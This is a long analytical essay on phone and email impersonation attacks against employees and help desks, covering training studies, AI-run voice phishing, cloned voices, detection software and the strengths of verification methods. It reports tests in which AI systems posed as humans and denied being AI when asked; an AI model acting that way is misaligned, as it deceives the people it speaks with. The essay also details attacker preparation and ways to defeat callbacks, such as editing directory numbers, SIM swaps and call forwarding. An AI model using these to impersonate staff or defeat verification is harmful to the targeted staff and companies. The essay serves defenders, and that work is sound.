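The effect may not last. *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, a 2016 paper by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, describes an experiment in which four students phoned 48 academic staff at Twente. The students told each employee that their computer was sending spam and asked them to download a program to fix it. Some departments had received a leaflet about scams and a card holder printed with a reminder to verify requests one week earlier, and others had received them two weeks earlier.

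Among staff who got no leaflet, 12 of 26 ran the program. One week after the leaflet, 1 of 11 did. After two weeks, 6 of 11 did, a slightly higher rate than without the leaflet.

This result rests on only 22 warned employees, although people often cite it as evidence that awareness fades within two weeks. If one more person in the one-week group had complied, that group's rate would have doubled. The researchers report p = 0.031 for the difference between the one-week group and the staff without material, but they used a chi-squared test, which is unreliable for groups this small. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small groups, gives about 0.06 on the same counts. The p-value for the difference between one week and two weeks is also about 0.06, so neither difference is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

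The way the researchers sorted people into groups is a bigger worry. After the call, they asked employees whether they remembered receiving the material, and put anyone who did not into the control group. The warned groups therefore contained only people who had noticed and remembered the leaflet, and who may already have been more careful. Anyone who received the leaflet, forgot it and then fell for the call would have raised the control group's compliance rate. The researchers planned to warn two-thirds of the potential participants, but more than half of those in the final analysis counted as unwarned, so quite a few people may have been moved into the control group.

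The leaflets also went to whole departments. Because colleagues share habits and talk to each other, 11 people from a few departments provide less evidence than 11 people chosen separately.

All 11 employees in the two-week group remembered the leaflet, but six still followed the caller's instructions, so forgetting that scams exist can't explain their compliance. They may not have connected the leaflet with the helpful person on the phone, which is one explanation the researchers consider.

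The thesis reports a larger telephone experiment with 92 people, probably including the original 48, in which 40% of unwarned employees and 17.2% of warned employees complied. A University of Twente news item gives 162 people for the telephone experiment, but this looks like a mix-up with the office-key experiment. The larger sample strengthens the evidence that a recent warning helps. It is weaker evidence of how quickly the effect fades, because the published summary doesn't break the result down by week.

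In Harris and colleagues' study, callers succeeded with 30% of the students they rang one to two months after the warning and 32% of those they rang after two to three months, which is practically no change. The warning's effect may have held steady, or it may have worn off before the first call. Without a group of unwarned students, there is no way to tell. The similar rates fit Bullée's result, but they would also fit a warning that never worked.

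The IRS tests show a similar pattern over a longer period. When auditors called employees in December 2004, only 35% complied, a far lower rate than in the tests before and after. The agency's computer security awareness week had ended on 3 December that year. The timing suggests that the auditors may have called when employees were most alert, although three tests on hand-picked employees can't prove it.

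### What the large email trials add

Researchers have tested training against phishing emails much more thoroughly than training against fraudulent phone calls. Emails take little effort to send, so a trial can include thousands of employees, while a telephone experiment includes a few dozen.

Addressing people by name can make them more likely to comply with an emailed request. In Bullée's email experiment, 593 Twente employees received a message asking for personal details. Of those who got a generic version, 19.3% complied, compared with 28.9% of those whose message addressed them by name. An attacker needs only a staff list to add the names.

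Many companies respond with embedded training. They send employees fake phishing emails, and anyone who clicks goes straight to a page explaining the mistake. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) notes that studies of this method contradict each other, and the results published in 2025 also conflict.

The most informative field experiment is a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, which followed more than 19,500 employees for eight months. It covered the hospital's annual training module and monthly fake phishing emails with embedded training. Training produced an improvement of just 1.7%, according to Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short*, a report on the researchers' presentation at the Black Hat security conference.

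heise's *Improvement of only 1.7 percent* reports that the annual training module had no measurable effect, and that employees who had taken it recently did no better than those who had taken it long ago. This is more discouraging than if the benefit had faded over time, because the module seems not to have helped in the first place.

Interactive lessons tailored to the particular fake email did better, with about a 19% reduction in risk, but few employees completed them. People who finish a lesson may also be more conscientious than people who close the window, which would explain some of the reduction.

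Rozema and Davis (2025) compared different forms of training among 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm and similarly found that none helped noticeably. Employees were more likely to click when the fake email was harder to recognise, so a company that tracks its click rate from month to month can improve the figure just by sending emails that are easier to recognise.

Other studies report much better results from training. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 organisations through a year of continuous training. The share of fake emails that led to a compromise fell from 8.5% to 2.8%, then rose to about 4.2%. KnowBe4, a company that sells such training, claims an 86% drop in phishing risk after a year across 14.5 million users, according to SecurityBrief's *Security training cuts phishing risk by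 86% globally in a year* (2025).

I trust the randomised trial more, despite KnowBe4's much larger numbers. KnowBe4 compares the same organisations before and after training, so its results also reflect anything else that changed over the year. Employees may have learned to recognise the fake emails in particular, and the emails may have become easier to spot. A randomised trial avoids this problem because trained and untrained employees face the same conditions.

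Tóth and colleagues' figures still show that the rate did not stay at its lowest point, even under continuous training. A company is probably wrong to assume that training people once is enough.

### What this means for training a help desk

The discouraging email results and Bullée's encouraging ones don't necessarily conflict. His leaflet covered the kind of deception the employees then faced, some of them a week later. An annual module covers many threats and may come months before any attack. My best guess is that a specific, recent warning reduces compliance noticeably for at least a few days, and that general training adds very little. No study has measured how long the benefit lasts in enough people to base a training schedule on the result.

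Even this guess is based on people who were protecting their own keys, computers and passwords, whereas a help-desk worker decides about someone else's account. She may be more alert than an academic who gets one odd call a year, or so used to resets that a false request doesn't stand out. Of these experiments, only Lee and colleagues' tested front-line support agents with more than a couple of calls, and it did not compare trained agents with untrained ones.

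A warning would have done little to help most of the agents Lee and colleagues called, because an agent at the three biggest carriers could be suspicious, ask every question in the procedure and still give the customer's number to an impostor. The researchers recommend better training but say it isn't sufficient without technical safeguards. They want carriers to hide customers' details from agents until the caller has proved who he is, so that agents can't hint at the answers.

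## What does AI add to an impersonator's chances?

Most of the callers described so far were people, and the machine that dialled work phones at Arizona State University could only play a recording. An AI caller might do better by copying a voice the target knows, arguing more persuasively, using more detailed knowledge of the target, or costing so little that the attacker can keep trying. The evidence is strongest for low cost. A cloned voice probably helps too, but researchers have hardly tested it on employees at work.

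### The largest experiment on AI callers

Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,100 American adults for *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*. Each participant heard one recorded scam call, or read its transcript, and said whether they would do what the caller asked. The calls used six AI voice models, with human callers for comparison, and the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of 37 conditions.

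The calls used five different stories. In two, the caller claimed to be from MasterCard or Gmail and talked about account security. The third asked for a donation, the fourth involved the police and a grandmother, and the fifth used a cloned voice to pose as a sister in distress.

Overall, 16.5% of participants said they would comply or were unsure, compared with 36.1% for the call in the sister's cloned voice. The odds of compliance with her call were 5.33 times the odds for the MasterCard call, which implies that only about one person in ten would or might have complied with the MasterCard call. The Gmail call was no more effective. So the routine technical story, the kind that worked at Twitter, was the least effective in this survey.

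Participants' ratings of how persuasive the caller was predicted compliance better than their ratings of how human the voice seemed, whether they thought the caller was a person or an AI. But they gave their persuasiveness and compliance answers within minutes of each other, and anyone inclined to comply would naturally call the caller persuasive. The result is better evidence that a human-sounding voice isn't essential than that persuasiveness causes compliance.

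The 16.5% could be too high or too low as an estimate of how many people would fall for a real call. It counts everyone who was unsure, and many of them might have hung up. But participants only had to judge a recording, with no caller waiting for an answer, and Bullée's experiments showed that people badly underestimate their own compliance. The comparisons between stories are more reliable than the percentages. None of the stories involved a work colleague, so applying even those comparisons to a help desk takes some guesswork.

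Four of the eight authors work at Meta, as Heiding and colleagues disclose, and the company's Llama was one of the models they tested.

### A familiar voice

The sister's call differed from the others in both story and voice, so its 36.1% doesn't isolate the effect of voice cloning. Human callers with no cloned voice got 32.6% when they asked for a donation and 24.1% with the grandmother story. Participants judged ready-made recordings, so they were presumably not hearing their own sisters, and a clone of their own relative's voice could be much more convincing.

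*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes an experiment with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair provided a voice to clone, and the other received a scam call in that voice from a number they trusted. The researchers found the combination of cloned voice and trusted number highly persuasive. Participants thought it would work best in a family emergency, and the only ready protection they could suggest was an agreed code word.

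The experiment had 14 participants and no comparison calls, so it can't provide a success rate or separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the number. Criminals seem to use both together. *When Your Clone Calls* (Šlerka, 2026) describes a call that Sharon Brightwell, an American, received in July 2025. Her daughter's number appeared on the screen, and she heard what sounded like her daughter's voice.

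The sound quality of AI voices is unlikely to hold attackers back. When Heiding and colleagues played participants ordinary speech with no scam in it, the best AI voices, including a clone, seemed as human as a real speaker.

A voice clone should help most when the approver knows the voice and treats it as identification, as when an accounts employee takes a call from a finance director she speaks to every week. A help-desk worker at a large company would recognize only a few people's voices, such as those of senior executives. A clone helps an attacker impersonate those people to her, but any plausible voice will do for impersonating an ordinary employee.

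### Better persuasion

AI is now better than skilled people at changing minds in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. In the first three, the persuader tried to change the participant's opinion on a British policy question, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and elite competitive debaters, and the best of them won cash prizes.

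| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

In the fourth experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. Chatting with the AI raised the average donation to Save the Children by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for fundraisers from a firm that had spent years collecting for the charity.

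The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters.

This matters for phone calls because reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, and most listeners would interrupt. Much of the AI's lead should therefore disappear in speech, although these experiments didn't test it. But even the slowed-down AI matched coached elite debaters, and most criminals are far less skilled. So AI could raise the average caller's skill a lot without exceeding the best human con artist.

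False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. An approver therefore shouldn't treat many fluent supporting details as evidence that a request is genuine.

Still, persuading someone about a policy is different from persuading a worker to break a rule. The participants had no procedure to follow and at most £1 to lose, and they were dealing with strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already know. They also found that most of the effect on opinions had faded months later. That would do little to protect a help desk, since a caller needs the worker to agree for only a few minutes.

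AI may be particularly effective when it has time to build a relationship. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 22 participants spent a week texting with what they believed were two people, one of whom was actually an AI, and they trusted the AI more. When asked to download an app at the end, 46% (about ten people) complied with the AI's request and 18% (about four) with the human's, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Outperforms Humans at Building Trust for Online Scams*. The gap is large, but a week of friendly messages is very different from a five-minute call to a help desk.

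### Detailed knowledge of the target

Personal details can make a request more convincing and can also get a caller through a security check. AI may help with both, but experiments have mostly tested the first.

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) compared generic scam emails with personalised ones. People clicked the link in 12% of generic emails, 54% of personalised emails written by human experts, and 54% of emails that AI personalised without human help.

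That is a very large gain over generic emails, but the personalised emails may also have been better written, so we can't attribute the whole gain to personal knowledge. The apparent tie between AI and the experts is also imprecise. The 2024 version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, had 101 participants in four groups, about 25 in each. With groups that small, the study could easily miss a real difference of 20 percentage points.

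Other research has found mixed results on how much tailoring helps. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one experiment in which AI messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects. Those experiments concern matching arguments to people. An impersonator benefits more from knowing a manager's name or a team's current project, because those details make the impersonator sound like an insider.

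An impersonator can also use such details to answer knowledge-based verification questions, which is how Co-op's caller got through. AI can collect published facts quickly, so an attacker can do for every employee the preparation that would otherwise take a day for one. It can't look up a fact that nobody has published or leaked. A help desk that already refuses to accept published or leaked facts as proof of identity is no more vulnerable when AI makes them easier to find.

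### Cost per attempt

Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main risk of AI voice phishing is that automation can make it profitable, not that AI is superhumanly persuasive. They estimated a scammer's hourly profit by subtracting the cost of the caller from the expected takings. A scammer using a human caller on American wages would lose $27 an hour. Llama, Play.AI and OpenAI's voice model would also lose money, while Gemini, Sesame and ElevenLabs would make between $1 and $3 an hour.

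Nearly all the gain seems to come from not paying anybody, since the difference between losing $27 and making a dollar or two is roughly an ordinary American hourly wage. So the scammer doesn't need an AI that is better at fraud than a person.

A profit of $1 to $3 an hour could also disappear if slightly fewer people comply than the survey suggests. It also excludes the cost of building the system, which the researchers estimate at $16,120 for about 260 hours of an engineer's time. To earn that back, a single line would have to call day and night for 226 days with ElevenLabs, 282 with Gemini or 655 with Sesame. But software can run many lines at once, and 100 lines making the same profit each would recover the cost in two to seven days.

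AI has less of a price advantage in much of the scam industry than a comparison with American wages suggests, because people held by force cost far less than American employees. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where many of the workers are victims of trafficking. In one operation of about 300 people that they mapped, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust, which is routine work that AI could readily take over. In an online comment, Heiding replies that the earlier email study found AI cheaper even than scammers in lower-income countries. That study estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable, though email doesn't involve the cost of generating live speech.

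Fully automated scam calls have been possible since at least 2024, when *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* tested an AI caller named ViKing on 240 participants. Many disclosed sensitive information even after an explicit warning. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) reports a finding by the security company Group-IB that a kit sold to criminals can use AI to run entire calls, with a synthetic voice posing as a bank employee. Selling the kit also spreads its development cost across the buyers.

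When calls are cheap, an attacker can make many of them, so a low success rate per call is no longer reassuring. Suppose each call has a 2% chance of success, independently of the others. An attacker who makes 100 calls has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Staff training that halved the chance per call would lower this only to about 63%.

Real calls aren't independent. A help desk would probably notice dozens of strange requests in a morning if its workers reported them, but few employees did so in the IRS tests.

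### Payment fraud with imitated executives

Low cost matters much less when a single call can bring in millions. In November 2026, American prosecutors announced charges against three men who allegedly used AI to defraud companies of about $129 million (US Department of Justice, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*, 2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) reports the prosecutors' claim that between 2024 and 2026 the men and their accomplices imitated the voices or images of lawyers at major firms and company executives, and got employees to wire money. The Associated Press's *3 Charged in Scheme to Use AI to Impersonate CEOs and Attorneys* (2026) reports that they often targeted accounting departments. Police arrested two of the men in Spain and one in Britain, and the United States is seeking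 their extradition. No court has yet tested the allegations.

If the allegations are true, this is far stronger evidence of AI impersonation than the help-desk breaches. It still doesn't show how many of the employees would have paid without the imitated voice or face. Long before voice cloning, fraudsters posed as chief executives and often got employees to pay simply by requesting a confidential transfer.

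The same fraudsters can imitate the voices of both an executive and the company's lawyer. An accounts employee who doubts the executive's call may feel reassured when the lawyer confirms the deal, so the lawyer's confirmation needs an out-of-band check too.

The economics also differ from the survey's. A group that expects to steal millions from one company can afford skilled human callers and weeks of research, so it might use AI only to produce a convincing face or voice and have a person handle the conversation. An estimate of $1 to $3 an hour is therefore of little use in judging how attractive such a fraud is.

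### Can staff hear the difference?

Teaching employees to recognize cloned voices, the obvious defence, may be difficult. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 American adults 16 short scam calls, eight in AI voices and eight by human speakers reading the same scripts. The listeners labelled only 37.5% of the calls correctly.

The researchers claim that this is worse than guessing, but they counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, so someone who always chose it would have scored zero. A fairer measure is d', which is zero when listeners are equally likely to call an AI voice and a human voice "AI". It was close to zero here, so these listeners could barely tell the voices apart.

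Listeners were often confident anyway. Many took pauses, breathing and filler words such as "um" as signs of a person. The researchers had written the filler words into every script, so the AI voices had them too. Reading scripted filler words may also have made the human speakers sound unnatural. More listeners chose "AI" than "human" for most of the human clips.

About 41% of the listeners had taken some cybersecurity training. They still got an average of 9.6 out of 16 clips wrong, compared with 10 for the whole group.

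The experiment used only two AI voices and two human speakers, all male and American. The AI voices were stock voices, not clones, so the results don't show whether an employee would notice something wrong with a copy of her own manager's voice. Her years of hearing the real voice might help her, or might make her stop listening critically once she recognizes it.

Heiding and colleagues attribute the apparently better results in the much larger survey to general suspicion, not an ability to detect AI. Participants who heard a voice correctly identified AI callers 70.3% of the time, but they recognized human callers as human only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the recording. People who often used AI were no better at detecting it than people who never did.

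Help desk workers who listened this way would doubt most genuine callers. They could not keep that up for long, because nearly every caller they doubted would be a real colleague who had forgotten a password.

Asking callers whether they are AI is no better. In tests by Gressel and colleagues, AI systems from all the major vendors posed as humans and denied being AI when asked.

Neil Kirk, who led the research behind Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud*, offers a good counterargument, that greater awareness of realistic AI voices could help prevent fraud. The university cites a Starling Bank survey in which nearly 46% of British adults had not heard of voice-cloning scams and 28% believed they had been targeted by one. However, people who can't recognize a cloned voice can't reliably tell whether they have been targeted.

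Kirk is probably right that people should know what AI voices can do. An employee who knows that a familiar voice doesn't prove who is speaking has a good reason to call back, and can explain it to an impatient executive without accusing him of being a fake. But detecting cloned voices is a different skill, and it isn't a workable defence for an approval step, because staff can't do it reliably and don't know when they have failed, and a human impostor would pass the test anyway.

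### The case for detection software

Unlike a tired worker, software can examine every call in the same way, whatever rank or urgency the caller claims. It can also pick up traces in the sound that people don't hear. It doesn't have to be perfect, because a company could use it only to trigger a callback, and a false alarm would then delay a genuine caller by a few minutes.

The most encouraging result comes from the email study, in which Heiding and colleagues had an AI model look for phishing. It caught 97.25% of the malicious messages and flagged no genuine ones. If a detector for calls worked nearly as well, it would be hard to justify not using it.

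Scam calls are harder to detect, though. Some detectors analyse the words and others analyse the sound. Kang, Choi and colleagues, in *Towards Safer Calls for Everyone*, found that some large models performed steadily across several tests on scam conversations but were weak at recognizing a dialogue's topic and structure. Li, Manickam and colleagues (2025), in *Talking Like a Phisher*, showed that an attacker can fool detectors that analyse words by rewording a call while keeping its meaning.

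Software that analyses words may be especially poor at detecting someone impersonating a colleague, because a false request for a password reset can be word for word the same as a real one. Gressel and colleagues found a similar problem in their study of romance scams, where three popular content filters caught 0.0% of the conversations because friendly messages look harmless. Those filters are built to detect content such as hate speech and threats, so a purpose-built detector should do better, but the wording may still contain no difference for it to detect.

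Analysing the sound avoids this problem, but phone lines degrade the audio, and an attacker can try different voice models until one gets through. Bhatti and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people and automated detectors share some weaknesses. They also mention watermarks, hidden signals that mark speech as synthetic. A watermark helps only if the maker of the voice model adds one, and a criminal can choose a model without it.

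Even an excellent detector would raise mostly false alarms if clones are rare. Suppose a help desk takes 10,000 calls in a month, five of them with cloned voices, and its detector catches 97% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of genuine voices. It would probably flag all five clones, along with about 100 genuine callers. That is acceptable if each flag leads to a callback, since about 105 callbacks a month is not much work.

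Workers would be wrong to treat the other 9,895 callers as verified, because some impostors use their natural voices. Some genuine callers also use synthetic speech because they have lost their own, so a flag is only a reason to check more carefully. Callers the detector doesn't flag should still have to pass the same identity check as everyone else.

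## Which ways of verifying a requester have held up?

Passkeys and hardware keys have the best record against impostors. In the summer of 2022, attackers lured staff at the internet company Cloudflare to a fake login page, where some employees entered their passwords. The attack failed partly because employees needed a physical security key to open any company application, according to Cloudflare's *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022).

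A help desk often can't ask for the key, because the caller says he has lost it. Calling back a number on file is probably the most reliable check that works over the phone, but it fails if the attacker has taken over that number.

Much of the evidence comes from the *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was a US government panel of officials and private security experts. Lapsus$ was a loose group, some of them teenagers, who attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies in 2021 and 2022, often by deceiving employees. The review describes which defences held against Lapsus$ and similar groups, and which failed.

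The table lists eleven checks, roughly from weakest to strongest. The order is a judgement, since nobody seems to have tested them all against the same attackers.

| Check | What passing it proves | What an impersonator needs | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the voice | The caller sounds like the person | A recording to clone | Little on record | A British energy firm paid about €220,000 (2019) |
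| Caller ID | The screen shows a familiar number | A way to falsify the number | Little on record | DirectDefense's test at a bank |
| Knowledge-based verification | The caller knows certain facts | Published, stolen or leaked facts | US Mobile agents refused seven of ten SIM swaps | Co-op |
| Texted code | Someone can read messages sent to that number | The number, or an owner who reads out the code | Partly, in Google's login data | SIM swaps by Lapsus$ |
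| Push prompt with number matching | Someone holding the registered device typed in the right number | The device, or its owner's cooperation | Some organisations that Lapsus$-style groups attacked | Still open to fake login pages |
| Callback to a number on file | Whoever answers that number confirms the request | The number, its call forwarding or the directory entry | The energy firm's second payment | Any case where the attacker answers the number |
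| Confirmation by a manager | The manager believes the request | A manager who doesn't check | Little on record | IRS tests |
| Agreed code word | The caller knows a shared secret | The secret | A similar personal question at Ferrari (2024) | Little on record |
| Identity document on live video | The face on screen resembles the document | A forged document and a convincing live fake | One Lapsus$ target adopted it, with no published results | A fake video meeting at Arup (2024), without a document check |
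| Passkey or hardware key | Someone is using the registered key on the genuine site | The key, control of the computer, or a help desk that registers a new key | Cloudflare | Okta's cases of intruders adding their own passkeys |
| Appearing in person | Someone who matches the records is there | A forged document and the nerve to turn up, or a corrupt employee | Little on record | Phone shops whose staff took bribes |

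### Checks that a caller can prepare for

An attacker can get a voice recording, a false caller ID and the answers to security questions before he calls. The FBI's *Scattered Spider* (2023), a joint advisory that American, British, Canadian and Australian agencies updated in July 2025, describes how the group of that name prepares. Its callers first phone to find out what a password reset requires. They then make more calls to employees and help desks to collect the facts they need about one particular employee before asking for the reset.

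A company therefore can't count on keeping its security questions secret, and adding more won't help much if the answers all come from the same leaked database. But several early calls asking how resets work would be a useful warning if help desk workers recorded such calls and somebody read the records.

A message from a genuine address can also be misleading. American phone and internet companies may release customers' data to police who request it in a life-threatening emergency. The Cyber Safety Review Board describes attackers who forged these requests, using official logos and government email accounts they had broken into. Researchers were tracking at least 112 internet domains that attackers had used for this, including some that belonged to law enforcement agencies.

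Replying to the sender would not have exposed the fraud, because the attacker controlled the mailbox. The Board found that the process often had no way to authenticate a request. It suggested standardised digital signatures, which would at least require the attacker to steal a signing key as well as take over a mailbox.

### Texted codes and push prompts

A texted code proves that someone can read messages sent to a phone number. The Board's review ranks codes sent by text or voice call as the weakest form of MFA, largely because attackers can take over the number with a SIM swap.

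The callers in Lee and colleagues' experiment had to persuade customer service agents to make each swap. Lapsus$ could skip this step by hijacking the accounts of phone company employees and contractors and making the swaps itself with the companies' software. It also advertised for insiders, offering as much as $20,000 a week. The Board heard of shop employees who made a swap for as little as $500 to $1,000.

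Phone companies can make SIM swaps harder. Lapsus$ tried to take over the mobile accounts of FBI and Defense Department staff through one American carrier, but failed because those accounts had extra protections. The Board wants carriers to let all customers lock their accounts against swaps, including swaps made by the carrier's own support staff.

An attacker can also get a code without taking over the phone number. The FBI advisory describes callers who pose as IT staff and ask employees for their one-time codes. This is a reason for help desks not to verify employees by having them read back a texted code. Even if the check works, it gets employees used to reading codes aloud to someone who claims to be from IT.

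A push prompt is an app message that asks a user to approve a login. Attackers who already had an employee's password sent prompts repeatedly, sometimes late at night, until the employee gave in. In a few cases they also posed as the help desk in chat messages and urged the employee to approve.

Number matching makes it harder to approve a login prompt without thinking. The login screen shows a number, and the user has to type it into the app. An employee woken by a prompt he didn't cause has no number to type. The Board found that number matching was an improvement for some organisations.

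Number matching helps less if the attacker is in contact with the employee, because the attacker can give them the number over the phone or display it on a fake login page. After the attacks, one organisation stopped using push alerts. Another turned off texted codes and kept only hardware-based logins and logins that required a passcode from the employee's screen.

### How a callback works, and how it fails

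A help-desk worker who calls back no longer has to judge how the caller sounds. She asks the person at the registered number whether he wants the reset. This works only if the caller has no influence over whom she reaches:

1. She ends the call. If she stays on the line or lets the caller transfer her, he decides who speaks next.
2. She takes the number from the staff directory. A number that the caller gives her could be the attacker's, and so could one from her screen, the support ticket or an email signature.
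3. She checks whether the directory entry has changed recently. If it has, she uses an older number or a different check.
4. She rings and describes the exact request. "Did you call us?" is too vague, because the real employee may have called that morning about a printer.
5. If nobody answers, she leaves the login alone, and she doesn't accept another number from the caller.

Workers could easily skip the third step, and an attacker may be able to edit the directory. Many companies let employees update their own phone numbers. Someone who has broken into an ordinary account can change the listed number to their own, call the help desk about a more valuable system, and answer the callback.

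If help-desk staff can both reset logins and edit the company directory, an attacker may need only one persuasive call to change an employee's phone number and a second to get the reset. Clorox alleges that its help desk responded to phone calls by changing the numbers that received employees' login codes. A company should probably treat a request to change a contact number as seriously as a request for a new password, and notify the employee of the change at the old number.

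A hijacked phone number is harder to deal with, because the worker can follow the callback procedure correctly and still reach the attacker. Besides SIM swaps, attackers can use port-out fraud, in which they pose as the customer and have the number transferred to an account with another phone company. They can also use call forwarding, which redirects calls without moving the number. If the attacker answers, the callback does harm, because the worker trusts the impostor more than she did before.

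SIM swaps are a realistic danger to callback verification. The FBI advisory lists them among the things Scattered Spider does before it calls a help desk, but doesn't report how often a swap has defeated a callback.

Calling a desk phone or using the company's internal calling system avoids relying on the mobile carrier. But an intruder already logged in as the employee may be able to answer an internal call or chat. Scattered Spider reads its victims' Slack, Teams and email to see whether anyone has noticed the break-in, and often joins the calls where staff discuss their response. The best callback channel therefore depends on what the attacker can already access. For a powerful account, it makes sense to use two channels that don't share a password or a phone company.

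Employees can use the same method on callers who claim to be from IT. The Twitter employees who received such calls could have hung up and rung the help desk's published number.

There are few named cases of a callback stopping an impostor. The Washington Post reported a 2019 case in which the head of a British energy firm sent about €220,000 on the orders of someone who sounded like his German boss. When the caller asked for more money, the executive phoned his boss directly, and the impostor called again while his real boss was on the line. The callback prevented a second payment, and calling back before the first would presumably have prevented that one too.

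### Asking someone who knows the caller

A manager can recognize an employee in ways that a help-desk worker can't. But as the IRS tests showed, a manager's confirmation proves only that the manager believes the request. It is more reliable if the manager contacts the employee separately, because the callback then comes from someone who knows the employee.

NIST's recovery contacts apply this idea. The user names trusted people in advance, and if he loses access, one of them receives a code and passes it on to him. An attacker has to deceive a friend or close colleague, who is more likely to notice something odd than a stranger at a help desk. But that person also knows the user's voice, so a cloned voice is more of a danger here.

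An agreed code word doesn't depend on the caller's voice or phone number. Participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* thought families should choose one that a scammer could not infer. A code word should suit a finance director and the two or three people who pay invoices for her. It suits a large help desk less well, because hundreds of workers would need access to thousands of secrets, and any worker who hears a code word could repeat it. If people email the word to each other, anyone who gets into the mailbox can read it.

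The best-known success came from an improvised question. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that a Ferrari executive had received a call from someone convincingly imitating the CEO's voice. The executive asked which book the CEO had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

The executive used knowledge-based verification, the same kind of check that failed at Co-op. But the fact was recent and known to very few people, and the executive chose it during the call, so the impostor could not have prepared. An intruder who had read their messages might have known the answer. A help-desk worker who has never met the caller can't use this method because they have no shared memories to ask about.

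### Live video and appearing in person

One organisation targeted by Lapsus$-style attackers began verifying employees by video before resetting their MFA. The Cyber Safety Review Board also recommends that phone companies require customers to show strong credentials over video before a SIM swap requested by phone or online. The Board reports no results from either measure, so video checks are a reasonable idea, but there is hardly any public record of how well they work.

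On a good video check, the worker compares the caller's face with the identity document and with a photo that the company already has. A caller could forge a document with his own picture on it, but to match the company's photo he would also need live video that looks like the employee.

AI is making live video easier to fake. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video meeting in which his colleagues, including the finance chief, were AI fakes. Nobody in that meeting was checking documents, so the case doesn't directly test that method. But it shows that a familiar face on a screen, like a familiar voice, doesn't prove who is there. A company that relies on video will probably have to keep making its checks stricter.

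In-person checks rule out most of the callers in these cases, because an attacker in another country can't walk up to an IT counter. An AI system that can make a thousand calls in a day also can't send that many people to reception. IDPro, an association for digital identity specialists, concedes that people can still cheat an in-person check, but points out that physical attacks are much harder to carry out on a large scale.

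Appearing in person proves little unless someone checks the requester's identity. In Bullée and colleagues' office-key experiment, most unwarned employees gave their key to a stranger who asked for it. An in-person check also doesn't constrain the employee handling the request. The Board found that attackers effectively exploited phone shops by bribing staff and stealing the devices staff used to change customers' accounts. Its remedies include requiring employees to pass a strong login check for each SIM swap they make.

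Remote workers are the main practical difficulty. A company could send them to its nearest office, but some would lose a day's work, and others may live too far away.

### Why hardware keys stopped the phishing

When an employee logs in with a hardware key or passkey, the genuine site sends a fresh challenge. The browser adds the address of the site it is visiting, and the key signs both. If the employee is on a fake site, the address is wrong and the genuine site rejects the signature.

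iTnews' *Twilio phishers went after Cloudflare, but failed* reports that three Cloudflare employees fell for the phishing scam and that the fake page could relay one-time codes as employees typed them in. Cloudflare said this would get past most two-factor logins.

Around the same time, attackers using very similar methods compromised Twilio, a communications company. Cloudflare and Twilio differed in more than their login methods, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the keys. Cloudflare also sells security products and gives them part of the credit. Its account is persuasive mainly because the way the keys work explains why stolen passwords and codes were not enough.

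The Cyber Safety Review Board, which looked at more cases, also found that hardware-backed logins using FIDO2, the standard behind security keys and passkeys, were the most resilient. McWalters advises companies to replace texted codes and push prompts with these logins, starting with executives.

Attackers can still get around security keys. Malware can steal a session cookie, the small file a browser keeps after a login so that the user doesn't have to log in again on every page. The page that targeted Cloudflare's staff also downloaded remote-control software, which would have let the attackers control an employee's computer if he had installed it. A bribed employee can also use his own key for an attacker.

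A help desk can use keys to verify callers who still have one. The worker asks the caller to log in to an internal support page, which shows whose key the caller used. An attacker would have to persuade the real employee to log in at that moment, which is even harder if the key signs the specific request. But many callers need help because they no longer have their key.

### The caller decides what he has lost

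Suppose a company gives every employee a hardware key, but its help desk replaces lost keys for anyone who knows an employee number. An attacker can then get a replacement by giving an employee's number and claiming to have lost the key, so the account is only as safe as the employee number.

The recovery problem is that a caller can claim not to have the strongest credential, so security depends on the fallback. He can also influence which fallback is used. If the help desk calls back on mobiles, he can say his phone was stolen, and if it asks for video, he can say his camera is broken. These things also happen to genuine employees, so the help desk needs a procedure for each. A caller who has rung earlier to learn the procedures knows which is the easiest to exploit.

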